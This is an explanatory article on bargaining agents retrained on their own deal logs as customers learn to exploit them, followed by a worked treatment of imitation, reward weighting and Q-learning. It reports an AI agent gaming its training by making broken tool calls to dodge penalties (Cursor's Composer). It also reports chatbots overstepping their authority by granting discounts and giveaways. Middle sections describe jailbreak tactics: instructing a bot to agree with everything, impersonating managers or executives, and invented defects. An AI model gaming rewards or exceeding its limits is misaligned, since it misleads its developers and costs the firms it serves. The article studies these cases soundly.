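# Retraining negotiation agents on their own deals when people exploit them

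## Bargaining agents and the cycle of retraining

A bargaining agent is software that exchanges offers with a person on behalf of a firm or another person. Online shops use such agents to haggle with customers, and large companies use them to agree prices and payment terms with suppliers. A firm can use the records of these negotiations to train the next version of its agent. The person on the other side, the counterpart, learns as well. People who find that a certain bluff brings a discount will use it again, the results will accumulate in the records, and an agent trained on them may start to treat everyone differently. People then respond to the retrained agent.

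### One price negotiation

A shop lists a mattress at £940 but would accept as little as £850, and a buyer would pay up to £900. The £850 and £900 figures are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each would still rather deal than walk away. The £50 gap between them is the surplus, which bargaining divides. The buyer opens at £820, the shop comes down to £900, the buyer goes up to £850, and they settle at £870. Each move toward the other side is a concession. At £870 the shop gets £20 of the surplus and the buyer gets £30. If either walks away, both get nothing, although any price between £850 and £900 would have left both better off.

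Neither party knows the other's reservation price, so each has a reason to claim less room to bargain than it has. A buyer who would pay £900 may well write that £870 is all she has.

The list price and final price in this example are real, and the rest is invented. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* that George McGowan, a software engineer in London, got a £940 mattress for £870 by haggling with a chatbot called Nibble.

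### Where these agents work

Nibble is a negotiation bot made by a British start-up of the same name. The company had about 300 clients, mostly online retailers, when the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 wrote about the bot's use at Industry West, a furniture seller. Industry West sets the largest discount the bot may give on each product. Within that limit, the bot responds to offers and defends the price by pointing to materials and warranty. Once the shopper agrees, it issues a discount code that expires within 48 hours. About 28% of shoppers who start a negotiation reach an agreement, and 11% of those buy, so roughly 3% of negotiations end in a sale. The average agreed discount was below the 20% that the shop gives any new customer for an email address.

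Nibble charges 2% of the sales it brings in. On an £870 mattress, a lost sale costs the vendor £17.40, while taking another £10 off the price costs it 20 pence. A retailer that cares about its margin may therefore want a different agent from a vendor whose income depends on closed sales.

Among vendors of purchasing agents, Pactum has the most public material. Its agents negotiate payment terms, discounts and prices with a client's suppliers. Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* reports more than 50,000 supplier negotiations for over 50 enterprises, and says 63% of contacted suppliers start a negotiation. Its best-known client is Walmart. According to FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, Pactum said its technology let Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once, for an average saving of 3%. More recently, Modern Retail's *AI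 is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cited Pactum's website as saying that Walmart has used the bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Most of these figures come from Pactum, which sells the product.

Firms differ in how much they let such a system decide alone. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes a progression from tools that only advise a human buyer, to systems that adjust prices within set limits while people make the critical decisions, to systems that close deals themselves. It places Walmart's negotiations over frequently purchased, low-margin items in the last group. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert still approves the final agreement.

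A customer-service agent also bargains when it has discretion over refunds or discounts for customers who threaten to cancel. The firm has a limit on what it will concede, the customer has a point at which he gives up or leaves, and neither knows the other's. Some customers now use their own software in these talks. The Business Times column *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes how Meta's Muse agent found a cheaper internet plan and offered to call the provider and ask for the retention team.

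### What a deal log holds and what it leaves out

A deal log is the stored record of past negotiations. Pactum advertises a "complete audit trail of offers, counteroffers and decision points" for each negotiation. For a shop bot, a useful entry would contain the messages in order, every offer and counter-offer, the product and its list price, the discount limit in force that day, and the outcome and price. It should also show whether an agreement led to a purchase. At Industry West 89% of agreements never became a sale, so a firm that counted every agreement as a success would mostly reward its agent for discount codes that nobody used.

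The log doesn't include the counterpart's reservation price. If a buyer accepts £870, her limit was presumably £870 or more, but the log doesn't show how much more. If she leaves after a final offer of £885, her limit may have been lower, or she may have found another shop or intend to try again tomorrow. Researchers who build negotiation systems treat this as a basic feature of the problem. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes in its formal definition of a negotiation a term for background information, such as each side's preferences and demands, which the others may not be able to see. It adds that methods for inferring a negotiator's preferences usually need a complete dialogue, which makes them hard to use during the negotiation.

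The log of an agent's past deals does not show whether the counterpart was bluffing. A buyer who says "I can't go above £870" may have £870 or £900, and the log records the same words either way. It also includes only the offers the agent made, so it cannot show what a different offer would have led to.

These gaps can cost the shop money. Suppose that many buyers tell the shop in the example that £870 is their limit, and that a fraction *q* of them would pay £900. If the agent accepts £870, the shop earns £20 above its reservation price on each sale. If the agent insists on £885, the shop earns £35 from each bluffer and nothing from the honest buyers, who leave, for an average of £35*q* per buyer. Insisting earns more when 35*q* is greater than 20, or when more than about 57% of these buyers are bluffing. If an agent has always accepted £870, its log contains no direct evidence about *q*,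 even if it records thousands of deals.

### The four steps

The cycle runs as follows.

1. The firm deploys a policy, meaning the rule or trained model that decides what the agent says or offers in each situation, and the log begins to fill.
2. People adapt. They try things, keep what works, and pass it on.
3. The firm retrains the policy on the log, which now describes dealings with people who had adjusted to the old policy.
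4. People adapt again, this time to the new policy, and their behaviour goes into the next log.

There is some anecdotal evidence for the second step. After McGowan posted his mattress deal, other users failed to trick the bot and compared discounts instead, and one reported getting down to £862. If that was the same mattress, every reader then knew that the bot's limit was no higher than £862. McGowan told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he expected people to start sharing guides to the best price. Industry West's marketing chief illustrated how some customers know about the standing 20% offer with the case of a shopper who held out for 20.6%. Automation can also make haggling easier for customers. Radar Digital's *Chinese store calls for end to repetitive negotiations with Qwen AI* describes a shop that asked customers to stop using Alibaba's Qwen assistant to haggle repeatedly, because the requests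 were overloading its service staff. Customers can change what goes into the log without deceit, just by comparing notes.

The firm's trouble starts at the third step, because the log records only how customers behaved toward one policy, after some of them had worked out how it responds.

### Retraining and other ways to change an agent

Retraining means updating an agent's policy on logs from its earlier versions. Firms also change their agents by hand, and most public information about bargaining agents concerns these manual changes.

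The simplest change is a new discount limit. Industry West's marketing chief, encouraged by early results, hoped to cut the discount for new customers from 20% to 10% and set the Nibble bot's maximum between 15% and 20%, although the bot could then go above 20% on some products. This would be hardening, a policy change that makes concessions rarer or smaller for everyone, and a manager could do it on a settings page without retraining the bot. Where a language model writes the replies, a firm can also edit the prompt, the written instructions the model receives before each conversation. The edit takes effect at once, and anyone with access can read it and reverse it.

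Some systems adjust their own settings by a fixed rule. In *The Required Components of Autonomous Negotiations Platform*, Pactum's chief executive, Korjus, explains that rule-based software calculates offers within terms and values the client has set, while language models handle personalised communication and add data to supplier profiles. The opening price can still change after each negotiation. When the client is paying for freight, the opening offer goes down if carriers tend to accept first offers and up if nobody is willing to serve the route. Carriers' responses therefore already affect later offers, and carriers who understood the rule would have a reason to turn down first offers. But the rule moves a few known parameters in a known direction, whereas retraining can alter how a model responds to any phrase in any situation, and no one can tell what changed by looking at the model's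 weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

### Firms that train on their own logs

The best-documented cases of this kind of retraining come from software that does not bargain. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, uses its users' reactions to retrain Tab several times a day. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests daily. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion's expected score is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 25%. Deploying a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer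 suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can be released as often as every five hours. They train on real users because simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it, an argument that applies at least as strongly to haggling. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer could therefore avoid a penalty by making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail, and training made such calls more common until Cursor began counting them as failures. A bargaining agent whose log omitted abandoned conversations could similarly drift toward replies that drive off the counterparts who bargain hardest. This is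 an inference from the coding case, and no one has reported it in bargaining agents.

A second example comes from customer support. Intercom, the company behind the support agent Fin, announced in August 2025 that it would train its own models, and Fin's website described the aim as learning "from every successful resolution". *AI model training and fine-tuning* (Doyle, 2025) lists the training data as the conversation between Fin and the end-user, attributes such as its date and the length of the answer, and the help articles that Fin retrieved. Intercom excludes conversations with human staff, as well as those of clients who opt out and of several other groups, including clients with workspaces hosted in the EU or Australia. It also removes anything that identifies the end-user. That is a sensible precaution, but if a firm removed every link between one person's bargaining conversations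 before training, the data could not show that a buyer who gave in at £900 in March came back in April and held out for £860.

The first main answering model from this programme, Apex 1.0, took over nearly all of Fin's English chat and email conversations in March 2026. Intercom trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and VentureBeat reported that the rewards were based on real resolution outcomes. In Intercom's own benchmarks, Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of issues without a human, against 71.1% for the best outside models in the comparison. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* calls the arrangement a "flywheel" for training further models. On Fin's page for the successor, Apex 2.0, Intercom claims 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and says that the model builds on what the company learned from Apex 1.0 in production. This second round of training after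 a first deployment is the closest public parallel to the third step of the cycle. However, Apex 2.0 also has a stronger base model, so the gain cannot be attributed to the new data alone.

These cases show that firms can run the loop quickly, but they are weaker evidence of how people react to it. A programmer who likes a suggestion has no reason to reject it, and Jackson and colleagues rely on this when they argue that real users make it harder for a model to cheat its way to a high score. A buyer, however, may reject an offer they like if refusing brings a better one. Because the firm's gain on price is the counterpart's loss, the feedback comes from someone with an interest in distorting it.

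### How little is public about bargaining agents

Vendors of bargaining agents say far less about training. Nibble's chief executive told Digital Commerce 360 that the company uses its own models for the chat and generative AI in specific places, which doesn't settle whether either is trained on past haggling. Korjus mentions A/B tests, in which different suppliers get different versions of a negotiation, and "improvements that come through machine learning algorithms", but says explicit rules govern the offers themselves. Revilla and Saenz come closest to reporting that an agent learned from its deals, writing that Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with a particular supplier. Retraining could explain that improvement, but so could adjusted parameters or a longer history with the supplier. Vendors also have a clear reason to say little, since counterparts would read any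 description of how the agent responds to pressure.

Academic researchers have mostly had to use other data. The largest price-bargaining collection in the survey by Zhan and colleagues holds 6,682 dialogues of about nine turns each, a fraction of the number Pactum says it has run. The survey proposes future work on negotiations with several parties, across cultures, and in media other than text, but not on repeated retraining against people who adapt.

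No published study appears to have followed a deployed bargaining agent through all four steps. To do so, researchers would need logs from at least two successive versions of the same agent, a way to recognise returning counterparts, and ideally a comparison group of customers who kept dealing with the old version.

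## What counts as exploiting a bargaining agent, and how people do it

A person exploits a bargaining agent when she uses bluff, deception or manipulation to get a concession that the agent would not have made if it had known the facts. The term does not imply that the behaviour is immoral or illegal. It covers impersonating the shop's manager, but also understating one's budget, which many people would call ordinary haggling.

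### Hard cases

Suppose a buyer for the £940 mattress cannot pay more than £855. She turns down £890 and £870, truthfully explains why, and is about to leave when the agent offers £855. This is only £5 above the shop's reservation price, but nobody has exploited the shop. An agent that knew her limit would have made the same offer, because a £5 gain is better than no sale.

Another buyer would pay £900 but writes that £870 is all she has. She is bluffing, and whether she also exploits the agent depends on what it would have done without the bluff. If it would have held out for £885 from a buyer it knew could pay £900, her bluff cost the shop £15. If it accepts £870 from anyone who declines two higher offers, the bluff made no difference.

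A buyer with the same £900 limit might offer £870 without saying what she can afford. This is not exploitation either, because she has misled no one, even though an agent that knew her limit would have asked for more. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models bargaining under partial information, draws much the same line for sellers. Its honesty scale gives 0 to a seller who lies about the lowest acceptable price, 1 to one who makes misleading claims without technically lying, and 2 to one who misleads nobody but withholds damaging information. The two higher scores go to more open sellers. If the scale were applied to buyers, scores of 0 and 1 would count as exploitation. The judge who scored the study's conversations knew both sides' reservation prices, so a firm could not score its customers this way from a deal log.

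Some users talk a bot out of its instructions, often by lying about who they are. A stranger might pose as a manager, for example, and get a discount that the agent would have refused a customer. The definition is harder to apply when the agent has all the facts and nobody says anything false. A customer may get a second discount for a scratch by repeating the same complaint. A practical test is whether the firm's own staff, reading the conversation with full information, would have allowed the concession on those grounds. They would probably refuse a second discount for the same scratch, but they might well give a patient buyer another £5. Some cases will stay unclear because honest buyers are persistent too.

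A customer can also gain from an agent's mistake without causing it or exploiting the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot told a man booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after flying. He believed it, but Air Canada refused his application. According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The tribunal held the airline responsible, and Mondaq reports damages of $650.88, essentially the difference between the two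 fares.

The same is true of Zack Giacomelli, whose case Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* describes. In June 2026 he asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy back his faulty 2021 X3, and a text from "Quinn from BMW Toronto" offered him about C$27,000, enough to pay off his loan. The dealer withdrew the offer, saying a chatbot had made it in error, but honoured it after the broadcaster CBC asked about the case. In a deal log, an error like this could look much like a successful trick, since both appear as a large concession the firm later regretted.

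### What chatbots promised and what firms honoured

The best-known public case dates from 2023 and involved a ChatGPT-based assistant on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that a software engineer got the assistant to write computer code and posted screenshots, and other people came to see what else it would do. One of them, Chris Bakke, instructed it to agree with whatever he wrote, then got it to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and to call the offer legally binding. According to Business Insider, the offer was not binding. The dealership did not honour it, so the title of The Decoder's *People buy brand-new Chevrolets for $1 from a ChatGPT chatbot* is wrong.

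The Decoder also reports a less famous deal from the same website. Colin Fraser posed as a dealership manager and got the price of a Chevrolet Trax cut by about 7%, from $18,633 to $17,300, plus extras that included a luxury weekend at a resort. A firm reviewing its logs would spot the one-dollar Tahoe at once, but could easily mistake a 7% discount for an ordinary sale.

The dealership added a new safeguard, but a user got around it by posing as OpenAI's chief executive. The site's chat then went offline. Aharon Horwitz, who runs Fullpath, the company that supplied the software, told Business Insider that far more attempts had failed than succeeded and that the logs showed people "at it for hours". The reporter reviewed some of the logs and confirmed that the assistant often refused. According to the article, Fullpath could now use these attempts to strengthen the chatbot's limits, though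 nobody at the company mentioned retraining it.

A small British business risked a larger loss in February 2026. The only first-hand account is the owner's Reddit post, so the customer's side is unknown. The site's chatbot answered questions and had no authority to offer discounts. According to the owner, one customer spent an hour persuading it to offer a 25% discount and then to raise it to 80%. Hinojosa reports in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the chatbot generated a coupon code, which the shop's ordering system rejected. The customer paid a deposit on a large order anyway and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. dev.ua reports that the order was for £8,000 and that the customer threatened to sue.

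Whether a firm must honour such promises depends partly on the customer's conduct. Hinojosa argues that courts should treat a chatbot like a human agent with apparent authority, so that a business is responsible for what it led a reasonable customer to believe the agent could do, whatever it had privately allowed. This argument is strong for Moffatt, who had no reason to doubt the chatbot. It is weaker for a customer who spent an hour working on a chatbot and then saw the checkout reject the code, and Hinojosa concedes that the customer's own actions make the British case simpler. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on AI agents and consumer law on 9 March 2026. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the guidance makes businesses responsible for what their agents do, even if another company built them.

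The Chevrolet assistant and the British chatbot could make promises but could not complete a sale. A person or a checkout system had to do that, so the firms could back out. Concessions are harder to undo when a bargaining agent can issue working discount codes or sign supplier contracts. A fixed cap on discounts, like Industry West's, rules out a one-dollar car but does little to stop a customer from bluffing her way to the largest permitted discount.

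### A shop run by a language model

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave a language model that kind of authority on a small scale. With Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, it had a version of its model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, and dealt over Slack with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees.

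Employees talked Claudius into numerous discount codes, and it let many other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. After one employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

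Much of this is not exploitation as defined above, because an employee who asks for a discount and gets one has not deceived anyone. Some of the losses did not come from pressure. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost without researching what they were worth. Anthropic speculated that the model granted requests too readily because it was trained as a helpful assistant.

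Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company then made the shop firmer. It upgraded the model, first to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to 4.5, but did not train one for the job. It gave Claudius a system for tracking customers, a web browser for checking prices, a permanent view of what each item in stock had cost, and payment links for collecting money before placing an order. New instructions required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before replying to a product request, which tended to make prices higher and waits longer. Anthropic counted this requirement among the most effective changes.

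The company also added a second AI agent, nicknamed Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive, set targets and rule on requests for leniency. After that, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour approved about eight lenient requests for every one it denied.

A refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it, so this could easily have been a bad trade. For example, if items sell for $10 and discounts are 25%, cutting the number of discounts in a given period from 100 to 20 saves $200. Tripling refunds from 10 to 30 costs $200 and cancels the saving, and the change loses money if there were originally more than ten refunds. Anthropic did not publish the original number of refunds, but it concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of the chief executive. It noted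 that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

The shop became more profitable, and weeks of negative margin largely disappeared. It isn't possible to tell how much each change contributed, because the model, the instructions, the tools and the customers' behavior all changed over the same months. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to employees tiring of pressing for deals, and says they had largely moved on to other tricks. One convinced Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Others tried to buy gold bars below market value. When the company later handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, the reporters found their own ways of getting things free.

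Project Vend is therefore a small example of people adapting to a firmer agent. The company adjusted the agent by hand, where another might have retrained it. The customers were unusual, though, because they worked for an AI company and many were trying to find the agent's weaknesses.

### How much people gain in tests

*Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023) is an early study of 41 negotiations between GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and visitors to a public event in central Europe. The visitors' goal was to buy a used car at the lowest possible price. The researchers instructed the model to negotiate hard and open at $45,000, and told it that similar cars sold for between $10,000 and $50,000.

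About 60% of the negotiations ended in a deal, at an average price of about $21,700, less than half the opening figure. About a quarter of the participants did not get below $30,000, the middle of the range, while about 10% paid less than $10,000. One person got the car for free, and in a pre-test the model agreed to pay the buyer. The model is now old, so these prices are not a reliable forecast for current agents.

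The kinds of tactic people used are more likely to carry over. Participants invented defects, told the model it had made a mistake, repeated a complaint or a number, asked for favours, or tried to override its instructions. Schneider and colleagues call most of these "reasoning hacks" because they exploit the model's excessive trust and weak logic.

By default, however, the model conceded little. It moved in small steps, often proposed meeting in the middle, and sometimes raised its price for no reason. One participant who offered $12,000 got a final offer of $34,000. In another conversation, the model went from asking $40,000 to accepting $4,400 once the participant changed the form of the offer. People who named a price and held to it could get the price down a fair amount, but not arbitrarily low. Many of the extreme results therefore came from manipulation, and buyers who haggled in the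 ordinary way often got a poor deal or none. Participants commonly walked away after two or more flat refusals, so a firmer model would have lost some of these sales.

There are two reasons for caution about the prices below $10,000. The instructions described a market range but never set a minimum, so the model broke no explicit limit. The car was also fictional, and the model made up its details, so it was a BMW in one conversation and an Audi in another. Complaining of rust on an invented car may have felt less like lying than it would with a real one.

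Newer work suggests that a buyer may not need to deceive a language-model seller to do well. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models negotiate car purchases with each other over ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition. To score a deal, they gave each side a utility *U*, a weighted sum of how well the terms suited it, and rescaled it as

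(*U* − *d*) / (*U*max − *d*),

where *d* is the utility of the worst contract the side could accept and *U*max that of its ideal one. A score of 0 means the side is no better off than at its walk-away point, and 1 means it got everything it wanted. When neither side knew the other's preferences, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.446.

Some of that gap may come from the scoring. The buyer's permitted prices ran from $20,000 to $45,000 and the seller's from $25,000 to $55,000. If a deal has to fall within both ranges, the best price a buyer can get is $25,000, which is 80% of the way from the buyer's worst permitted price to the buyer's ideal. The best price a seller can get is $45,000, which is only two-thirds of the way from the seller's worst permitted price to the seller's ideal.

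The behaviour of the two sides is stronger evidence. When they wanted different options on terms such as model or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. When the seller was given a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, its score fell to 0.402 and the buyer's rose to 0.719. The sellers' reasoning showed that they had understood the list, but they used it mainly to give buyers what they wanted.

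The final price also depended far more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. If that holds against people, a buyer could gain by opening low, which is legitimate bargaining by any definition. Cosentino and colleagues only tested models bargaining with each other, using two models from 2025.

Studies differ on how readily models concede. *LLM Rationalis?* compares human negotiators with four language models and finds the models rigid. They anchored at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible and failed to adjust to the situation or to their own bargaining power. A study described by Horton (2026) put people and several models through the same multiplayer bargaining games and found that the models made more concessionary proposals, although both groups earned about the same in total. The set-ups may explain the difference, and a single model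 can show both patterns, as GPT-3.5 did with the used car. In *PrefBench*, a simulation in which a seller must price a bundle of car options without knowing what the buyer would pay, a model can close many deals and still price badly. A firm that judged its agent by the share of negotiations ending in a sale could miss the bad pricing.

### Why people take advantage of machines

Money is an obvious motive, and many visitors to the Chevrolet site clearly came out of curiosity. Experiments with economic games suggest that people are also more willing to take advantage of a cooperative machine than of a cooperative person. Karpus's research group reported this in 2021 and called it algorithm exploitation.

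*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the two games the group used. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player can then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players choose at the same time. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting when the other cooperates. Points converted into money, and each participant played one game once, against either a person or an AI agent.

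American participants cooperated significantly less with the AI agent than with a person. They were more willing to take advantage of cooperation when it came from a machine. Distrust doesn't explain the difference well, because they expected the machine to cooperate about as often as a human would.

To see whether this holds elsewhere, Karpus and colleagues ran the same games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier study. The Japanese participants cooperated equally with humans and machines, though Karpus and colleagues had predicted that they would also exploit machines, perhaps less than Americans did. Americans felt bad about exploiting a human but not a machine, while Japanese participants felt the same about both. This fits the idea that guilt normally restrains people and that many Americans don't feel it toward software, but it doesn't prove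 that guilt causes the difference. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may lack this restraint because they think a machine cannot be hurt, or because they don't see its cooperation as the result of weighing its own interests against theirs.

The amount of exploitation in a firm's logs may depend on where its customers live. The Japanese results come from online workers in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed since.

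### From games to shops

Most exploitation in bargaining happens through conversation, but the players in these games could not talk to each other, and the rules openly allowed the selfish choice. Taking 100 points is closer to accepting a mistaken offer than to falsely claiming that an airbag is broken. Someone who would take the points may still refuse to lie, so the games could overstate how many customers will deceive an agent.

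Customers can gain more money than the players did, though. Choosing 100 points over 70 earned an American player about 60 cents more, while a large discount can save a customer hundreds of pounds. A customer can also try again after a failure and read about what worked for others. But she usually has to give a name and address, and the firm can cancel the order. A shop's agent also represents a person or company, and a customer may feel guilty about cheating a small family business even if she feels nothing toward its chatbot. Participants in the games were told that the AI agent was being developed to reason like a human, which gave them little information about anyone who might lose by their choice.

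Experiments also give every participant a chance to exploit the agent, whereas most shoppers never think of it. Horwitz estimated that several hundred dealers were using Fullpath's chatbots. He told Business Insider that the people who came to trick the Watsonville dealer's chatbot did not behave like normal shoppers, who ask about brake lights and service appointments. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but his description is plausible.

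Even a small group can fill much of a deal log, however. Negotiations in the used-car study lasted 8.4 minutes on average, so the British customer's reported hour with the chatbot was as long as about seven typical negotiations. Such a conversation could count as one training example or as dozens, depending on how the firm processes its log. The age of the records matters too. Anthropic noticed that its employees' attempts to exploit an AI-run shop slowed after many months, as the shop became normal to them. A firm that retrained its agent on records from the first few weeks could be preparing it for tricks that most customers had already stopped trying.

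## How a new bargaining policy is learned from a deal log

Retraining methods differ in which logged conversations they use and how much weight they give each one. The simplest methods copy what the old agent did, while more complex ones estimate what each offer was worth and choose the best one. Ten imaginary chats with the mattress shop's agent will illustrate the differences. In each chat, the buyer has just written "I can't go above £870", and the agent must choose its next offer. The shop gains the price minus its £850 reservation price if the buyer pays, and nothing if the buyer leaves.

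| Agent's offer | Chats | What happened | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept £870 | 7 | All seven bought | £20 |
| Ask £885 | 2 | One bought, one left | £17.50 |
| Hold at £900 | 1 | The buyer bought | £50 |

The shop gained £225 in all, or £22.50 a chat. In the formulas below, *s* is the situation the agent faces (here, the conversation so far), *a* is the agent's offer, *r* is the gain, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the new policy makes offer *a* in situation *s*. A real log covers thousands of situations, no two quite alike, so a real method also has to generalise between them.

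### Copying the log

Imitation trains the new policy to make the logged offers as probable as possible. It maximises

Σᵢ log π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the logged chats. The sum is largest when the new policy's probabilities equal the frequencies in the log, so the new agent accepts £870 in 70% of cases, asks £885 in 20% and holds at £900 in 10%. If buyers behave as before, it earns the same £22.50. The gain *r* appears nowhere in the formula, so a bad habit gets copied as faithfully as a good one.

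If the firm drops the chat that ended without a sale and imitates only the nine deals, the probabilities change to 78%, 11% and 11%. Dropping that chat removes half the examples of the £885 offer and the log's only evidence that the offer can drive a buyer away.

A model trained by imitation also inherits the gaps in its training data. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant always did the persuading and almost never had to decline anything. They then gave the model $100, told it to keep as much as it could, and had other language models ask it for money. On average, the model gave away 12.4% of the money before this training and 83.5% after it. Its average concession on the first turn alone rose from $4.71 to $29.78.

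Imitation can also teach a model to refuse. When Sadab and colleagues trained a smaller model to copy two models that never lost the game, its losses fell from 95% of the money to 1%. Every player was a language model, so these figures don't predict how much people could extract from a shop's agent. But they suggest that the number of refusals in a log strongly affects any model trained to copy it.

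### Copying only the best deals

A firm that wants better results than the old agent's can train the new one to imitate only the most profitable chats. The formula stays the same, but the sum includes only chats where *r*ᵢ meets a threshold. With a threshold of £30, two of the ten chats remain, the sales at £885 and £900. The new agent offers each of these prices half the time and never accepts £870.

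Based on the log's averages, this policy should earn £33.75 a chat, half of £17.50 plus half of £50. But the £50 comes from one buyer. If only half of such buyers would pay £900, that offer is worth £25 and the new policy earns £21.25, less than the agent it replaced. The filter selects partly for good offers and partly for buyers who happened to have money.

### Weighting deals by reward

Reward weighting keeps every chat but counts the profitable ones more. In its simplest form it maximises

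Σᵢ *r*ᵢ log π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ).

Each offer's probability is then its share of the total gain. Accepting £870 brought in £140 of the £225, so it gets 62%. Asking £885 gets 16% and holding at £900 gets 22%. The negotiation in which the buyer left has a weight of zero, so the failure does not lower the offer's probability.

Subtracting the average gain from each reward fixes this. The £885 chat that ended without a sale now has a weight of −£22.50. Because this weight is negative, it pushes the policy away from that offer. The successful £885 chat has a weight of +£12.50, each acceptance of £870 has −£2.50, and the £900 sale has +£27.50. Training on these weights moves the agent toward £900 and away from the other two offers, again based on a single buyer.

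*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) applies this idea to language models. Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) uses a fixed log to learn a policy that earns more reward, without trying new actions during training. The method does this through ordinary fine-tuning with a weight on each conversation, which takes less computation than most reinforcement learning. One version standardises the rewards. The trained models answered questions and learned when to ask the user for clarification. The paper calls the quality of the log critical, and adds variety to it by simulating conversations with different amounts of randomness in the model's replies. A shop's log has that variety only if the old agent sometimes made different offers to similar buyers.

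### Learning the value of each offer

Q-learning estimates a value function, Q(*s*, *a*), the total gain the agent can expect if it makes offer *a* in situation *s* and bargains well from then on. When the offer ends the chat, as in the table, Q is the average gain, which is £20 for accepting, £17.50 for offering £885 and £50 for holding at £900. An agent that always chooses the option with the highest value would hold at £900.

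Most haggling takes several turns. An agent that asks £885 and meets a refusal can still go back to £870, so the value of asking includes what it can earn afterwards. Q-learning handles this by training the estimates to satisfy

Q(*s*, *a*) = *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′),

where *s*′ is the situation after the buyer replies, the maximum is over the offers *a*′ the agent could make next, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later gains. Since the value of a late offer feeds into the value of earlier ones, the method can combine a good opening from one chat with a good ending from another.

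The maximum causes trouble because the neural network gives a value to every possible offer, including those that nobody has tried. For example, a straight line fitted to the ten chats puts the value of insisting on the £940 list price at about £66, although no buyer in the example would pay more than £900 and the real value is zero. An overvalued offer looks like the best one, so the maximum selects it, and the formula then passes the error back to the earlier turns of the conversation. An agent learning from live customers would ask £940, lose the sale and lower its estimate, but an agent learning from a fixed log never gets that correction.

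Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the training objective:

α × [log Σₐ exp Q(*s*, *a*) − average of Q(*s*, *a*) over the logged offers].

The logarithm is close to the highest value the network gives any offer, so the penalty grows when unlogged offers look better than logged ones. Nothing in the log supports the network's value for £940, so training keeps pushing it down. A larger α also makes the method more cautious about rare offers. If the gains are in tens of pounds and the agent can make only the three logged offers, £900 has the highest value when α is below about 1.8, and accepting £870 has the highest value when α is above that. With a very large α, the values reflect how often the old agent made each offer, and the method becomes imitation again.

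Implicit Q-learning avoids unlogged offers altogether. It replaces the maximum with V(*s*), an optimistic average of the values of the offers in the log. To find V it minimises the average of

*w* (Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*))²,

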